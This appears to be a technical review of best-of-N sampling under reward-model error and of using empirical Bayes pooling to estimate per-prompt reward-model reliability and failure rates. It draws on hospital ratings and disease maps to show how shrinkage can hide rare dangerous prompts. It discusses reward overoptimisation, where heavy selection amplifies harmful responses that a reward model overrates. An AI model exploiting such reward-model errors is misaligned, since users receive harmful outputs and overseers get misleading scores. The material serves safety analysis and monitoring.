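C measures how rarely the language model produces what the better source would. If 5% of the model's responses are good and the better source always gives one of those, C is 20. The first term falls as N grows, because a good response is more likely to be among the draws. The second rises because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as a single draw does, including the responses the reward model overrates most. The mean squared error on the returned response can therefore reach N times ε².

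The two terms balance when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), so if the error is eight times larger, the balancing N is a quarter as large. The shortfall is then proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang, Block and colleagues prove that no choice of N does better in the worst case. Other ways of choosing among the draws can reduce the shortfall to the order of ε. If the reward model's error falls by a factor of 1,000, the worst-case shortfall falls by a factor of 100 with best-of-N and 1,000 with the best method.

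They also present a method that reaches this limit. It picks a response at random, with a probability that rises with the score above a threshold, instead of always returning the top one. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. But the ideal threshold depends on C and ε for that prompt, and the operator doesn't know ε. Huang, Block and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to know at what N the harm begins, especially for individual prompts.

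Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that best-of-N looks poor partly because of how the earlier paper measures success. Reward models learn from comparisons, so the absolute size of a reward may mean little. They instead measure success by win rate, the probability that the returned response is better than a random one from the same language model. The reward model's error is the share of random pairs it orders wrongly. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two papers agree when true reward has only two values, such as right and wrong, because a well-tuned best-of-N is then optimal by either measure.

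The win rate is a reasonable measure for everyday conversation but a poor one for rare, dangerous responses. If one response in 1,000 is dangerous and the reward model scores it highest but orders all other pairs correctly, the model's pairwise accuracy is still 99.8%.

| N | Win rate | Chance of returning a dangerous response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 93% | 1.6% |
| 31 | 94% | 3.1% |
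| 256 | 77% | 23% |

The win rate is highest at about N = 31, where the user sees a dangerous response about thirty times as often as with a single draw. A dangerous response counts as one lost comparison in the win rate, the same as a response that loses because of a clumsy sentence.

Sriraman and Block accept that a large N still does harm, and they suggest a simple fix: draw N responses and return a random one from the top 1/M of the scores. With N = 256 and M = 16, the operator picks at random from the top 16. In the example, the chance of returning the dangerous response is then 1.6%, the same as for best-of-16, and it doesn't change as N grows. The operator still has to choose M, and the right choice again depends on how often the reward model is wrong on that prompt.

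### Five labelled pairs

Suppose an operator collects five pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. A person picks the better response in each pair, and the operator checks whether the reward model agrees. A beta-binomial fit to the agreement counts from all the prompts gives a Beta(15, 5) prior for the reward model's pairwise accuracy on each prompt. This prior has a mean of 0.75 and carries as much weight as 20 extra pairs.

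On one prompt, the reward model agrees with the person on only one of the five pairs. The raw accuracy is 0.20, and the pooled estimate is (15 + 1)/(20 + 5) = 0.64. From the raw accuracy, we would expect more draws to make the returned response worse, but from the pooled estimate, we would expect the reward model to be a little below average and still useful.

Even if the true accuracy were 0.75 on every prompt, about 16 in 1,000 would have at most one correct pair in five by chance. The operator therefore expects to see results this bad whether or not any prompt is a real exception. Much depends on how accuracy varies across prompts:

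| True accuracies | Prompts with at most 1 correct, per 1,000 | Estimate for a prompt with 1 correct | Chance that its true accuracy is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 on every prompt | 16 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Beta(15, 5) | 28 | 0.64 | 8% |
| 0.20 on 1% of prompts, 0.75 on the rest | 23 | 0.63 | 22% |

The last two rows give almost the same estimate, but under the beta distribution an accuracy near 0.64 is likely, while in the last row no prompt has such an accuracy. The 0.63 there is the average of a 78% chance of 0.75 and a 22% chance of 0.20. With 1,000 prompts, the full set of counts would give the operator some evidence about which row is closer to the truth. But even an operator who knew that the last row was right couldn't tell whether this prompt was one of the exceptions.

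Labeling ten more pairs on the same prompt would help show whether the reward model is unreliable there. If its true accuracy on the prompt is 0.20, it gets four or fewer of the ten right 97% of the time, compared with 2% if its accuracy is 0.75. Checking only the prompts with at most one correct pair, of which there are about 23, takes about 230 more labels, while checking every prompt takes 10,000.

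The calculation assumes that one response in each pair is better than the other. If responses differ in true quality only by being safe or harmful, most random pairs are ties. When 5% of responses are harmful, only 9.5% of pairs contain one safe and one harmful response, so an operator needs about 53 random pairs to get five useful ones. Useful safety labels are therefore scarcest on prompts that rarely produce harmful responses, where one overrated response can do the most damage as N grows.

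Pooling works much better when the reward model fails on a whole group of prompts. If 15 of the 1,000 prompts are about poisons, they have 75 labelled pairs between them. With an accuracy of 0.75, the reward model would get about 56 of those pairs right, plus or minus 4. With an accuracy of 0.20, it would get about 15 right, which is too far below 56 to be chance. Pooling is useful here, as it was when Fogliato and colleagues estimated accuracy by topic, because the prompts in the group behave alike. But the operator has to think of the group first, and pooling won't reveal a prompt within it that fails for its own reasons.

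### Comparing scores across prompts

A prompt's average score includes an arbitrary offset that pairwise training leaves undetermined, so an operator short of labels can't safely treat an unusually high average as a sign that the reward model is unreliable on that prompt. Every response to the prompt gets the same offset, so estimating, shrinking or subtracting it can't change which response best-of-N returns. Nor can the offset be used to tell whether the reward model puts the responses in the right order.

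The offset matters only for decisions that compare scores from different prompts, such as which responses to keep as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted prompt means on HelpSteer, and the selected responses became less helpful. Shrinking the estimated means with empirical Bayes first didn't prevent the loss. When they used separate prompts to choose how much of the mean to subtract, the best amount was zero for five of the six main reward models.

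The subtraction replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses. The removed responses had average ratings of 3.15 to 3.31, and the added ones had averages of 2.65 to 2.92. The selection shifted from prompts with good responses towards prompts with poor ones, but the order of responses within each prompt stayed the same.

Being reliable within prompts is therefore different from being reliable across them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. The larger of the models trained without it had slightly higher pairwise accuracy, 76.1% compared with 75.3%, but the responses it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower.

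The undetermined offset also makes it hard to set a minimum score below which the system should refuse to answer. A threshold that kept 30% of responses on one part of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% on a related dataset, HelpSteer2, for five of the six reward models. Such a minimum is more important with best-of-N, which returns a response even when all of them are bad. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found that the number of unacceptable responses that passed as acceptable more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

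Their solution is to let annotators either choose the best response to a prompt or reject them all. The score then becomes the log-odds that a person would choose the response over rejecting everything, so zero has the same meaning on every prompt. The system draws small batches of responses and stops when one passes a calibrated threshold. If none does, it can decline to answer or pass the question to a person. This reduced the number of falsely accepted responses by 70% compared with ordinary best-of-N. The improvement depends on new information from annotators, which pooling the old comparisons could not have provided.

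### Predicting uncertainty for each response

Some methods use data from other prompts to learn how much to trust each score. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) introduces BetaPRM, a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. To label a step, developers usually sample several continuations from it and count how many reach the right answer. Ordinary training treats three successes in four as a success rate of exactly 75%. BetaPRM instead predicts a beta distribution for the success rate, and training maximizes the beta-binomial likelihood of the counts. This is the model used earlier for failure rates, except that a and b now depend on the text of the solution. The mean a/(a + b) is the reward, and a + b indicates how reliable it is.

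Suppose a kind of step succeeds 75% of the time on average. If every such step has a success rate near 75%, BetaPRM should learn a large a + b. If half of them always succeed and the other half succeed 50% of the time, the a + b that matches this spread is only 2. The reward is 0.75 in both cases, but in the second it could be far off for any particular step. With InternVL2.5-8B, one of the four base models tested, BetaPRM improved best-of-N accuracy by an average of 3.37 points over four benchmarks.

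When BetaPRM scores a new prompt, its reliability estimate comes entirely from training data on other prompts, like the regression estimate for an area with no survey respondents. If a step looks like thousands of sound steps but fails for a reason that isn't visible in the text, BetaPRM will give it a high reward and a high reliability estimate.

The predictions can also go wrong when the language model changes. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that process reward models often give scores that are too high when the solutions come from a different language model than the training data did. Its method, QR-PRM, uses calibration data to predict quantiles of the success rate and chooses N from those quantiles. For a 90% chance of at least one success, a middle estimate of 50% requires four independent draws, while a lower quantile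 of 30% requires seven.

A related approach returns the response with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest score. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. They take these features from a pretrained language model and estimate the weights from people's choices. The confidence interval around a score is wide if few training examples had similar features. The expected loss compared with a perfect choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons in the training data.

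In the question about the South African president, the response that named Zuma scored 1.5, and the best response that named Ramaphosa scored 1.2. Suppose the standard errors are 0.4 and 0.1. The lower ends of the 95% intervals are then 0.7 for Zuma and 1.0 for Ramaphosa, so choosing the response with the highest lower bound gives the right answer. This works here because the reward model was trained on few responses like the wrong one, so that response's score was more uncertain.

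Now suppose that all the training comparisons date from before February 2018, when Zuma resigned. The annotators consistently preferred answers that named him, which was correct at the time. The reward model was trained on many such answers, so the interval around the high score for Zuma is narrow, and choosing by the lower bound gives the wrong name. Four times as many comparisons from the same period would halve the width of the interval without moving its centre. The method of Liu, Lu and Sun can give less weight to groups of annotators whose choices seem less reliable, but it can't detect a mistake that all the annotators share.

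Pooled estimates of reliability miss the same errors if the labels come from the same source. If an operator tests the reward model with five pairs from those annotators, it will order all five "correctly". With the Beta(15, 5) prior, the pooled estimate of its accuracy on this prompt is then 0.80, which is above average. To find the error, the operator needs labels from someone who knows who the current president is.

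## When does shrinkage make the estimate for a dangerous prompt worse?

Shrinkage makes an estimate worse when the prompt's true value lies far enough from the common mean. In the normal model, this distance has a simple formula, and most prompts lie within it. Dangerous prompts often lie beyond it, because a prompt is dangerous when its failure rate is far above those of the others.

### The distance at which shrinkage starts to hurt

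Averaged over all prompts, the expected squared error of the pooled estimate is (1 − w)²σ² + w²τ². For one prompt whose true mean lies a distance d from the known common mean, d² takes the place of τ²:

(1 − w)²σ² + w²d²

The prompt's own average has an expected squared error of σ², so shrinkage does worse when

w²d² > σ² − (1 − w)²σ² = w(2 − w)σ²

Dividing by w² and substituting w = σ²/(σ² + τ²) gives

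d² > σ² + 2τ²

Shrinkage therefore raises the expected squared error for every prompt that lies farther than √(σ² + 2τ²) from the common mean.

In the earlier example with four draws, σ² and τ² are both 0.25, so the limit is 0.87. If the true means are normally distributed, about 8% of prompts lie beyond it. For a prompt whose true mean is 2.0 above the common mean, pooling raises the expected squared error from 0.25 to 1.06. Nearly all of this error is bias, because the pooled estimates for that prompt average 1.0 above the common mean. An operator who checks every prompt with an estimate more than 1.5 above the common mean would check this one 84% of the time using its own average, but 2% of the time using the pooled estimate.

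With τ² still at 0.25, the limit changes with the number of draws:

| Draws | Distance at which shrinkage starts to hurt | Share of prompts beyond it | Squared error for a prompt 2.0 away, own average → pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1% | 1.00 → 2.60 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 8% | 0.25 → 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 11% | 0.13 → 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 13% | 0.06 → 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 15% | 0.016 → 0.028 |

More draws put more prompts beyond the limit, but they also make the damage smaller.

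Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of empirical Bayes in economics, prove the same limit without assuming normal distributions. They also explain that the unpooled estimate has the smallest worst-case error for a single unit. Shrinkage gives up this protection in exchange for a lower average error, which is worthwhile if only the average matters.

In practice, shrinkage improves the estimates for most units. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) used 17 Facebook experiments that each compared between 3 and 72 versions of a message. The researchers treated the measured results as the truth, simulated new experiments with a fifth of the data, and applied the James–Stein estimator. The total squared error fell by about 15% on average and didn't rise in any experiment. Estimates improved for 85% or 90% of the versions (the paper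 gives both figures). The versions that lost accuracy were extreme ones, and their 95% intervals also missed the truth most often.

Even so, shrinkage led to better decisions. In simulated experiments that gradually sent more users to the most promising versions, it typically raised the chance of showing a user the best version by 5% to 10%. But mistakes did little harm there, because the second-best message is usually almost as good as the best. Dimmery and colleagues also didn't expect any version to be far better than the rest, because every version combined the same few wordings, images and buttons. They warn that the simple James–Stein estimator tends to do poorly when most effects are near zero and a few are large.

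### A few dangerous prompts among many ordinary ones

Failure rates could easily follow that pattern. Suppose most prompts fail in 0.5% of responses and a few fail in 40%. The operator labels eight responses to each prompt and finds two failures for one prompt.

If 1% of prompts are dangerous, the failure rates have a mean of 0.9% and a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. The beta distribution with this mean and standard deviation has a + b = 4.7 and gives the dangerous prompt an estimated failure rate of 16%.

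The correct prior has two groups instead of one smooth curve. The probability of exactly two failures in eight responses is 20.9% for a dangerous prompt and 0.068% for an ordinary one, a ratio of about 308. Ordinary prompts outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1, so the odds that this prompt is dangerous are 308 to 99, or a probability of 76%. The correct estimate of its failure rate is 0.76 × 40% + 0.24 × 0.5%, or about 30%.

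If only 0.1% of prompts are dangerous, the matching beta prior gives 5%. The correct odds are then 308 to 999, which means a 24% chance of danger and an estimate of 10%. The estimates for other counts are:

| Failures in 8 | Raw rate | 1% dangerous: beta prior | 1% dangerous: correct prior | 0.1% dangerous: beta prior | 0.1% dangerous: correct prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
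| 1 | 12.5% | 8.2% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 16.0% | 30.4% | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 23.9% | 39.9% | 7.7% | 39.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 31.7% | 40.0% | 10.1% | 40.0% |

The beta prior gives wrong estimates because each additional failure raises the estimate by the same amount, 1/(a + b + n). The correct estimate barely moves after one failure, which an ordinary prompt can easily produce by chance. It then jumps with further failures, because an ordinary prompt almost never fails three times in eight. No choice of a and b can reproduce that jump, so the beta estimates are too high after one failure and too low after two or three.

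The problem gets worse as dangerous prompts get rarer. The variance between prompts falls, so the beta prior's a + b rises from 4.7 to 33.4 and the pooling gets stronger. When 0.1% of prompts are dangerous, even a prompt that fails in all eight draws gets an estimated failure rate of 19.7%, so an operator who intervenes at 20% would never intervene. Pooling with this prior reduces the average squared error over all prompts by 81%, but more than triples it for the dangerous ones.

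If only ten of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, rather than 100, the correct estimate for the prompt with two failures also falls, from 30% to 10%. With 100 dangerous prompts, about 21 dangerous prompts and 7 ordinary ones would have exactly two failures. With ten, about 2 dangerous prompts and 7 ordinary ones would, so most prompts with two failures are ordinary. However, as with the five labelled pairs, the estimate averages two very different possibilities, and no prompt has a failure rate near 10%.

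*On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (Simon and Simon, 2013) shows by simulation that the wrong prior can hide even obvious exceptions. Of 1,000 true means, 990 were 0 and ten were 6, and each measurement had a standard error of 1. The James–Stein estimator did very well on the 990 but, in the paper's words, "completely" shrank away the other ten. By its formula, a measurement of 6 would become about 1.6. This happens because the estimator applies the same weight to every measurement, and the 990 zeros largely determine that weight. Lack of data was not the problem, since luck can't explain a measurement six standard errors from zero.

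### Too few prompts above the threshold

Even with the right prior, a list of pooled estimates understates how many prompts are dangerous. Take the normal example with four draws again, and count the prompts that lie more than 1.0 above the common mean:

| | Standard deviation across prompts | Prompts more than 1.0 above the mean, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True means | 0.50 | 23 |
| Prompts' own averages | 0.71 | 79 |
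| Pooled estimates | 0.35 | 2 |

Noise makes the prompts' own averages vary more than their true values do. Shrinkage overcorrects for this, leaving the pooled estimates with only 1 − w times the true variance. An operator who used the pooled estimates to count the prompts above the threshold would miss over 90% of them.

Hull and Kolesár found the same pattern in data from North Carolina on how much elementary schools raise test scores. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.109, compared with 0.121 for the unpooled estimates and 0.097 for the pooled ones. The variance of the pooled estimates was therefore about 21% too small.

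This happens because the posterior mean is the best estimate of a prompt's value under squared error, not of whether that value lies above a threshold. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011), a doctoral thesis, explains that applying a non-linear function to the best estimate of a quantity generally does not give the best estimate of the function's value. A prompt with a pooled estimate of 0.8 still has some chance of having a true value above 1.0, but counting the pooled estimates above 1.0 ignores that chance. The posterior probability that a prompt's value lies above a threshold is called its exceedance probability. Adding up the exceedance probabilities of all 1,000 prompts gives the right expected count, 23, as long as the prior is right.

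The same shortcut can also overstate a danger. In the example with 0.1% dangerous prompts, the prompt with two failures has a correct estimate of 9.8%. Putting 9.8% into 1 − (1 − p)^16 gives an 81% chance of at least one failure in 16 new draws. The real chance is 29%, because the prompt is probably ordinary, and ordinary prompts rarely fail.

### When prompts with few draws are different

The usual formulas also assume that a prompt's number of draws is unrelated to its true value. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) calls this assumption prior independence and notes that popular empirical Bayes methods often make it. Estimates for the prompts with the least data shrink the most, so if the assumption is false, they shrink towards a mean that comes mainly from prompts unlike them.

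With language models, dangerous prompts might have fewer labels because annotators skip disturbing responses or because a kind of harmful request is new. Suppose 900 prompts have 16 labelled responses each and fail 1% of the time, while 100 prompts have two labelled responses each and fail 20% of the time. The average failure rate across prompts is 2.9%, and the matching beta prior has a + b = 7.7. The estimates for the 100 prompts then put 79% of their weight on the common mean, and they average 6.4%. Their expected squared error is still lower than without pooling, because estimates from only two responses are so noisy. But the estimates are systematically too low, and adding more prompts of the same two kinds wouldn't correct this. Pooling the 100 prompts separately would give estimates near 20%.

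Hull and Kolesár found that the worst-performing middle schools had the noisiest estimates. They add that lower-quality hospitals may see fewer patients, which would make their estimates noisier too. Their guarantee that shrinkage lowers the average error holds only if outliers don't have larger standard errors than other units. If they do, shrinkage can raise even the average error, although it still helps if no outlier is very large.

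Pooling unlike groups can remove much of the gain from shrinkage or even make predictions worse. Xie and colleagues compared methods for predicting baseball players' batting in the second half of the 2005 season from the first half. Pitchers bat less often than other players and usually less well. One empirical Bayes method reduced the prediction error by 88% for pitchers alone and by 60% for the other players alone, but by only 10% when it pooled everyone. Another method, based on weighted least squares, did 7% worse on the combined group than no pooling. Xie and colleagues attribute such results to the normal prior and to the link between a player's ability and his number of times at bat. Duan and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, similarly point out that training machine learning models on unlike tasks together can work worse than training on each task separately.

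### What a missed danger costs

A method that minimizes squared error penalizes an estimate that is 20 points too high as much as one that is 20 points too low. For an operator, though, the high estimate may mean an unnecessary check, while the low one may mean that users receive harmful responses.

The posterior mean is still useful for decisions. Hull and Kolesár show that when the loss from a wrong decision is proportional to the distance between the true value and the cutoff, the best rule is to compare the posterior mean with the cutoff. Suppose each harmful response carries a loss of 100 and each refusal a loss of 5. Refusing is then better when the expected failure rate is above 5%. The operator should therefore refuse the prompt with two failures, since its correct estimate is 9.8% even if only 0.1% of prompts are dangerous.

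For other decisions, the operator needs the probability of danger. If missing a dangerous prompt is 20 times as bad as checking an ordinary one, a check is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The prompt with two failures has a 24% probability of being dangerous, so the operator should check it. An operator who only compared the 9.8% estimate with a limit of 20% would skip the check.

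### Unpooled estimates mislead too

The raw estimates aren't safe either. An operator looking for danger starts with the most extreme prompts, and these are usually extreme partly by chance. In the normal example with 1,000 prompts and four draws each, the highest observed average will be about 2.3 above the common mean, but that prompt's true mean will be only about 1.15 above it. The pooled estimate for that prompt is also about 1.15 above the common mean on average.

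Simon and Simon call this selection bias, and they measured how much of the error it causes. They ranked 1,000 noisy measurements and subtracted the average bias for each rank from the measurement at that rank. They could calculate this bias because they knew the true means. This correction removed 99.8% of the squared error when all the true means were zero, and 48% when the true means varied as much as the noise.

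The arguments for and against shrinkage can both be right because they average over different things. If a prompt's true mean is 2.0 above the common mean, its pooled estimates average only 1.0 above it over repeated samples. But among all prompts whose observed average is 2.0 above the common mean, the true means also average 1.0 above it, so the pooled estimate is right for them as a group. The operator sees only the observed average, so the second comparison is the relevant one if the prior has the right shape.

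Confidence intervals have the same problem. For the prompt with the highest observed average, the ordinary 95% interval contains the true mean only about a third of the time. Pooled 95% intervals contain that prompt's true mean more often, but for a prompt that really is 2.0 above the mean, they contain the true value only 11% of the time. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (Hoff and Tokdar, 2025) proves that no interval can fully solve this, because any interval that has 95% coverage for a group whenever that group has the highest observed average, whatever the true means are, has infinite expected width.

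They illustrate the choice with a county that uses test scores to identify an underperforming school. The county superintendent may be satisfied with intervals that are right 95% of the time on average over the schools that might be selected. The staff of one school would want that accuracy when their own school is selected. An operator responsible for a million prompts is in the superintendent's position, but if one of those prompts could cause serious harm, the operator would want that accuracy for that particular prompt.

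How badly raw rates mislead depends on the ordinary prompts. Take 10,000 prompts, ten of which fail 40% of the time, and suppose the operator investigates every prompt with an estimate above 20% after eight draws:

| Failure rate of ordinary prompts | Estimate | Dangerous prompts found (of 10) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Raw rate | 9 | 7 |
| 0.5% | Pooled, beta prior | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | Pooled, correct prior | 7 | Almost none |
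| 5% | Raw rate | 9 | 570 |
| 5% | Pooled, correct prior | 2 | Almost none |

When ordinary prompts almost never fail, the raw rate works well and pooling with the wrong prior works very badly. When they fail 5% of the time, the raw rate mixes the nine dangerous prompts with hundreds of ordinary ones, and even the correct pooled estimate misses eight of the ten. Eight draws are then too few to separate the two groups with any estimate.

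The argument from selection is therefore strongest when the true values are close together and weakest when a few are far from the rest. In Simon and Simon's example with ten means of 6, the largest of the 990 other measurements would be only about 3.2, so the ten highest measurements are extreme because their true means are. An operator who knew that such a group existed could choose a prior that allows for it. But if 0.1% of prompts are dangerous, a sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, one dangerous prompt from which to learn that the group exists.

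## What went wrong when hospitals and disease maps were smoothed?

When Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, smoothed its hospital death rates, small hospitals looked about average even though their heart attack patients died more often. On disease maps, smoothing can reduce a district's estimated risk to about 1.3 times the expected risk when the true figure is three times. Researchers could find and largely correct the hospital error because it affected a group they could identify by size. The error on disease maps is much harder to avoid because it affects single districts that no known feature identifies in advance.

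### Small hospitals that looked average

Medicare's website Hospital Compare gave each hospital a death rate for the 30 days after a heart attack. The national rate was about 15%. A hospital with ten such patients at average risk has a 20% chance of no deaths and an 18% chance of three or more, so raw rates at small hospitals contain a lot of noise. Medicare therefore used a hierarchical model, in which the log-odds of death for a patient at hospital h are

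α_h + x·β

Here x lists the patient's risk factors, such as age and earlier heart attacks, and α_h is the hospital's own effect. All the hospital effects come from a single normal distribution, so their estimates shrink towards one national mean, and the estimates for hospitals with few patients shrink most.

However, hospitals with few patients tend to have higher death rates. In *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions*, Ross, Normand and colleagues (2010) studied 734,972 hospital stays for heart attacks and found that patients were less likely to die at hospitals that treated more patients per year. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) checked the Hospital Compare model against Medicare claims for 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated the average death rate at small hospitals, and adding patient volume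 to it improved its predictions.

George, Ročková and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, explain why the error was hard to see. They fitted the same kind of model to two years of Medicare data and used it to predict deaths over the next six months. In those six months, the fifth of hospitals with the lowest volume had 1,302 heart attack patients in total, fewer than two each. So few patients can't show that a single hospital's predicted death rate is wrong. But about 369 of the 1,302 patients died, while the model predicted 301 deaths. Chance would typically move that total by only about 15.

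Patients at small hospitals were also older and sicker. To allow for this, George and colleagues matched each of them to five similar patients at the fifth of hospitals with the highest volume:

| | Death rate at small hospitals | Death rate of matched patients at large hospitals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 points |
| Predicted with one national mean | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 points |
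| Predicted with a mean that depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 points |

George and colleagues call this a failure of calibration. Without ratings, a patient could follow the general advice to avoid hospitals that rarely treat heart attacks. Predictions for single hospitals may improve on that advice, but if the advice is right, taken together they should agree with it. The Hospital Compare predictions instead made small hospitals look about as safe as others, because the model assumed that size made no difference and no small hospital had enough patients to override that assumption.

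These errors all went in the same direction, as they did for the prompts with the fewest labels in the earlier example, so they don't cancel as random errors tend to when many hospitals are added together. George and colleagues also warn against taking Stein's theorem to mean that shrinkage never does harm, since shrinking towards the wrong target can make estimates much worse.

### Shrinking towards hospitals of similar size

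To correct the target, George and colleagues let the mean of α_h depend on the logarithm of the hospital's volume, much as the Fay–Herriot model replaces a common mean with a regression prediction. The estimated slope implies that a patient's odds of dying are about 1.6 times as high at a hospital with 10 heart attack patients in three years as at one with 1,000. If volume made no difference, the slope would be near zero and the model would be essentially the same as before. The deaths in the six test months were also about 900 billion times as likely under the new model as under the old one.

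A fuller version added the numbers of nurses and trainee doctors per bed, and whether the hospital could perform procedures such as bypass surgery. It also let the spread of the hospital effects depend on volume. Small hospitals differed more from one another than large ones did, so using a single between-hospital variance had shrunk their estimates too strongly, as well as towards the wrong value.

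George and colleagues classed a hospital's death rate as high only if its whole 95% interval lay above the national rate. The old model classed all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume as average, while the fuller model classed 906 of them as high and 210 as average. Hardly any of these hospitals had enough patients for their own records to justify a high rating, so the rating mostly means that hospitals like them have high death rates.

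Even with a better model, the published figures could mislead because of how Hospital Compare calculated them. It divided a hospital's predicted death rate by the rate expected if a typical hospital had treated the same patients, then multiplied by the national rate. But a typical hospital is much smaller than the one where a typical patient is treated, so its death rate can differ from the national rate. Suppose nine small hospitals treat 10 patients each with a death rate of 25%, and one large hospital treats 910 similar patients with a rate of 14%. The rate among all 1,000 patients is 15%, but the average of the ten hospital rates is 23.9%. The formula gives each small hospital 25/23.9 × 15%, or 15.7%, which is close to the national rate. George and colleagues recommend publishing the predicted death rate if every patient in the country went to that hospital, which would be 25% for each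 small hospital here.

Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, made a similar comparison for aortic valve replacement, a heart operation that many hospitals perform rarely. They used data on 115,084 Medicare patients at 1,166 hospitals. In the table, a ratio of 1 means as many deaths as the patients' own risk factors predict:

| Operations at the hospital | Actual ratio for the whole group | Median ratio with one national mean | Star ratings that differ when volume is added |
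|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 | 29.1% |
| 25 to 49 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 8.5% |
| 50 to 124 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 10.4% |

Patients at the smallest hospitals died almost twice as often as expected, but the standard model estimated that deaths at the median hospital in that group were only 2% above expectation. When Glance and colleagues added hospital volume to the model, its median ratios of deaths to expected deaths no longer differed significantly from the actual ratios. They also converted both sets of estimates to ratings of one to five stars, as Medicare does. Of 93 hospitals with fewer than 25 operations and three stars under the standard model, 56 fell to one or two stars when volume was included.

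Medicare publishes ratings only for hospitals with at least 25 cases, and Glance and colleagues conclude that the standard method doesn't distort those hospitals' star ratings. But it does distort their estimated death rates. Patients at hospitals with 25 to 49 operations died 37% more often than expected, yet the standard model estimated slightly fewer deaths than expected at the median hospital in that group. The stars can still agree because they are coarse and because the rating method sets the boundaries between them separately for each set of estimates. The 25-case cutoff also leaves a quarter of hospitals without published ratings, and as a group these hospitals have the worst results.

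### Is it fair to use volume?

A small hospital with excellent care gets a worse estimate because other small hospitals do badly, and it has too few patients to prove that it is different. George and colleagues accept this objection and suggest publishing each estimate's uncertainty and looking for features that separate good small hospitals from bad ones. Glance and colleagues leave policymakers to decide whether warning patients is worth misclassifying some good hospitals. An expert panel commissioned by Medicare had already recommended considering targets that depend on volume, but by 2020 Glance and colleagues knew of no developer that had submitted such a measure for endorsement.

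Volume is also not the right target for every condition. *Do small hospitals have lower quality?* found that heart attack mortality in England was 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points lower in hospitals with more than 550 beds than in those with fewer than 400, compared with an average of 5.3%. But overall mortality was, if anything, higher in the larger hospitals, and deaths from stroke and hip fracture were not significantly linked to size. For sepsis, *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients* combined 17 studies and found that the odds of death were about 10% lower at high-volume hospitals, although results varied greatly between them.

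Even for heart valve operations, the evidence on volume conflicts. UT Southwestern's *More not necessarily better with heart valve operations* (2017) reports that a study of nearly 700 hospitals found little correlation between the number of valve operations and deaths during the hospital stay. The study's senior author said that judging hospitals purely by volume would misclassify nearly 45% of them. This is a stronger argument against ratings that use only volume than against shrinkage towards a volume-based target. With shrinkage, a hospital with many patients keeps most of its own result, and if volume doesn't predict deaths, the estimated slope for volume should be close to zero.

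### A hot spot on a disease map

Disease maps show each small district's relative risk, which is the number of cases divided by the number expected from the age and sex of the residents. Because most districts have few cases, researchers usually smooth the map with a hierarchical model. In *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004) tested how well this smoothing recovers a pattern they had created.

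Richardson and colleagues used the 532 wards of Yorkshire, districts with about 5,000 people on average, and took the expected numbers of cases from data on prostate cancer in middle-aged men. The true relative risk was 1 in most wards and 1.5, 2 or 3 in the rest. The wards with raised risk were either five isolated wards, four neighbouring ones, or 20 clusters spread across the county. They also multiplied the expected counts by 2, 4 or 10, and simulated each combination 100 times.

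The standard model splits the logarithm of a ward's risk into one part that resembles the average of its neighbours and another that is independent of them. A ward's estimate therefore shrinks partly towards those of nearby wards, much as an operator might shrink a prompt's estimate towards those of prompts with similar embeddings.

Smoothing removed most of the noise. In one set of simulations, the raw relative risks of ordinary wards ranged from 0 to 11, although the true value was 1 in all of them. After smoothing, nearly all were between 0.9 and 1.1.

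But the model also smoothed away much of the real risk. In an isolated ward with a true risk of 3, the average estimate was 1.31 with about 5 expected cases, 1.55 with 11, and 2.35 with 54. When the true risk in the same ward was 1.5, the average estimate never exceeded 1.05, even with 54 expected cases, so the ward would look almost normal on a map.

Richardson and colleagues therefore also used exceedance probabilities. They flagged a ward if the probability that its relative risk exceeded 1 was more than 80%. This rule detected the following shares of wards with raised risk:

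| Expected cases per ward | Risk 1.5, isolated / cluster of four | Risk 2, isolated / cluster of four | Risk 3, isolated / cluster of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% / 18% | 30% / 42% | 74% / 95% |
| 11 | 12% / 30% | 52% / 74% | 98% / 100% |
| 22 | 22% / 53% | 76% / 97% | 100% / 100% |
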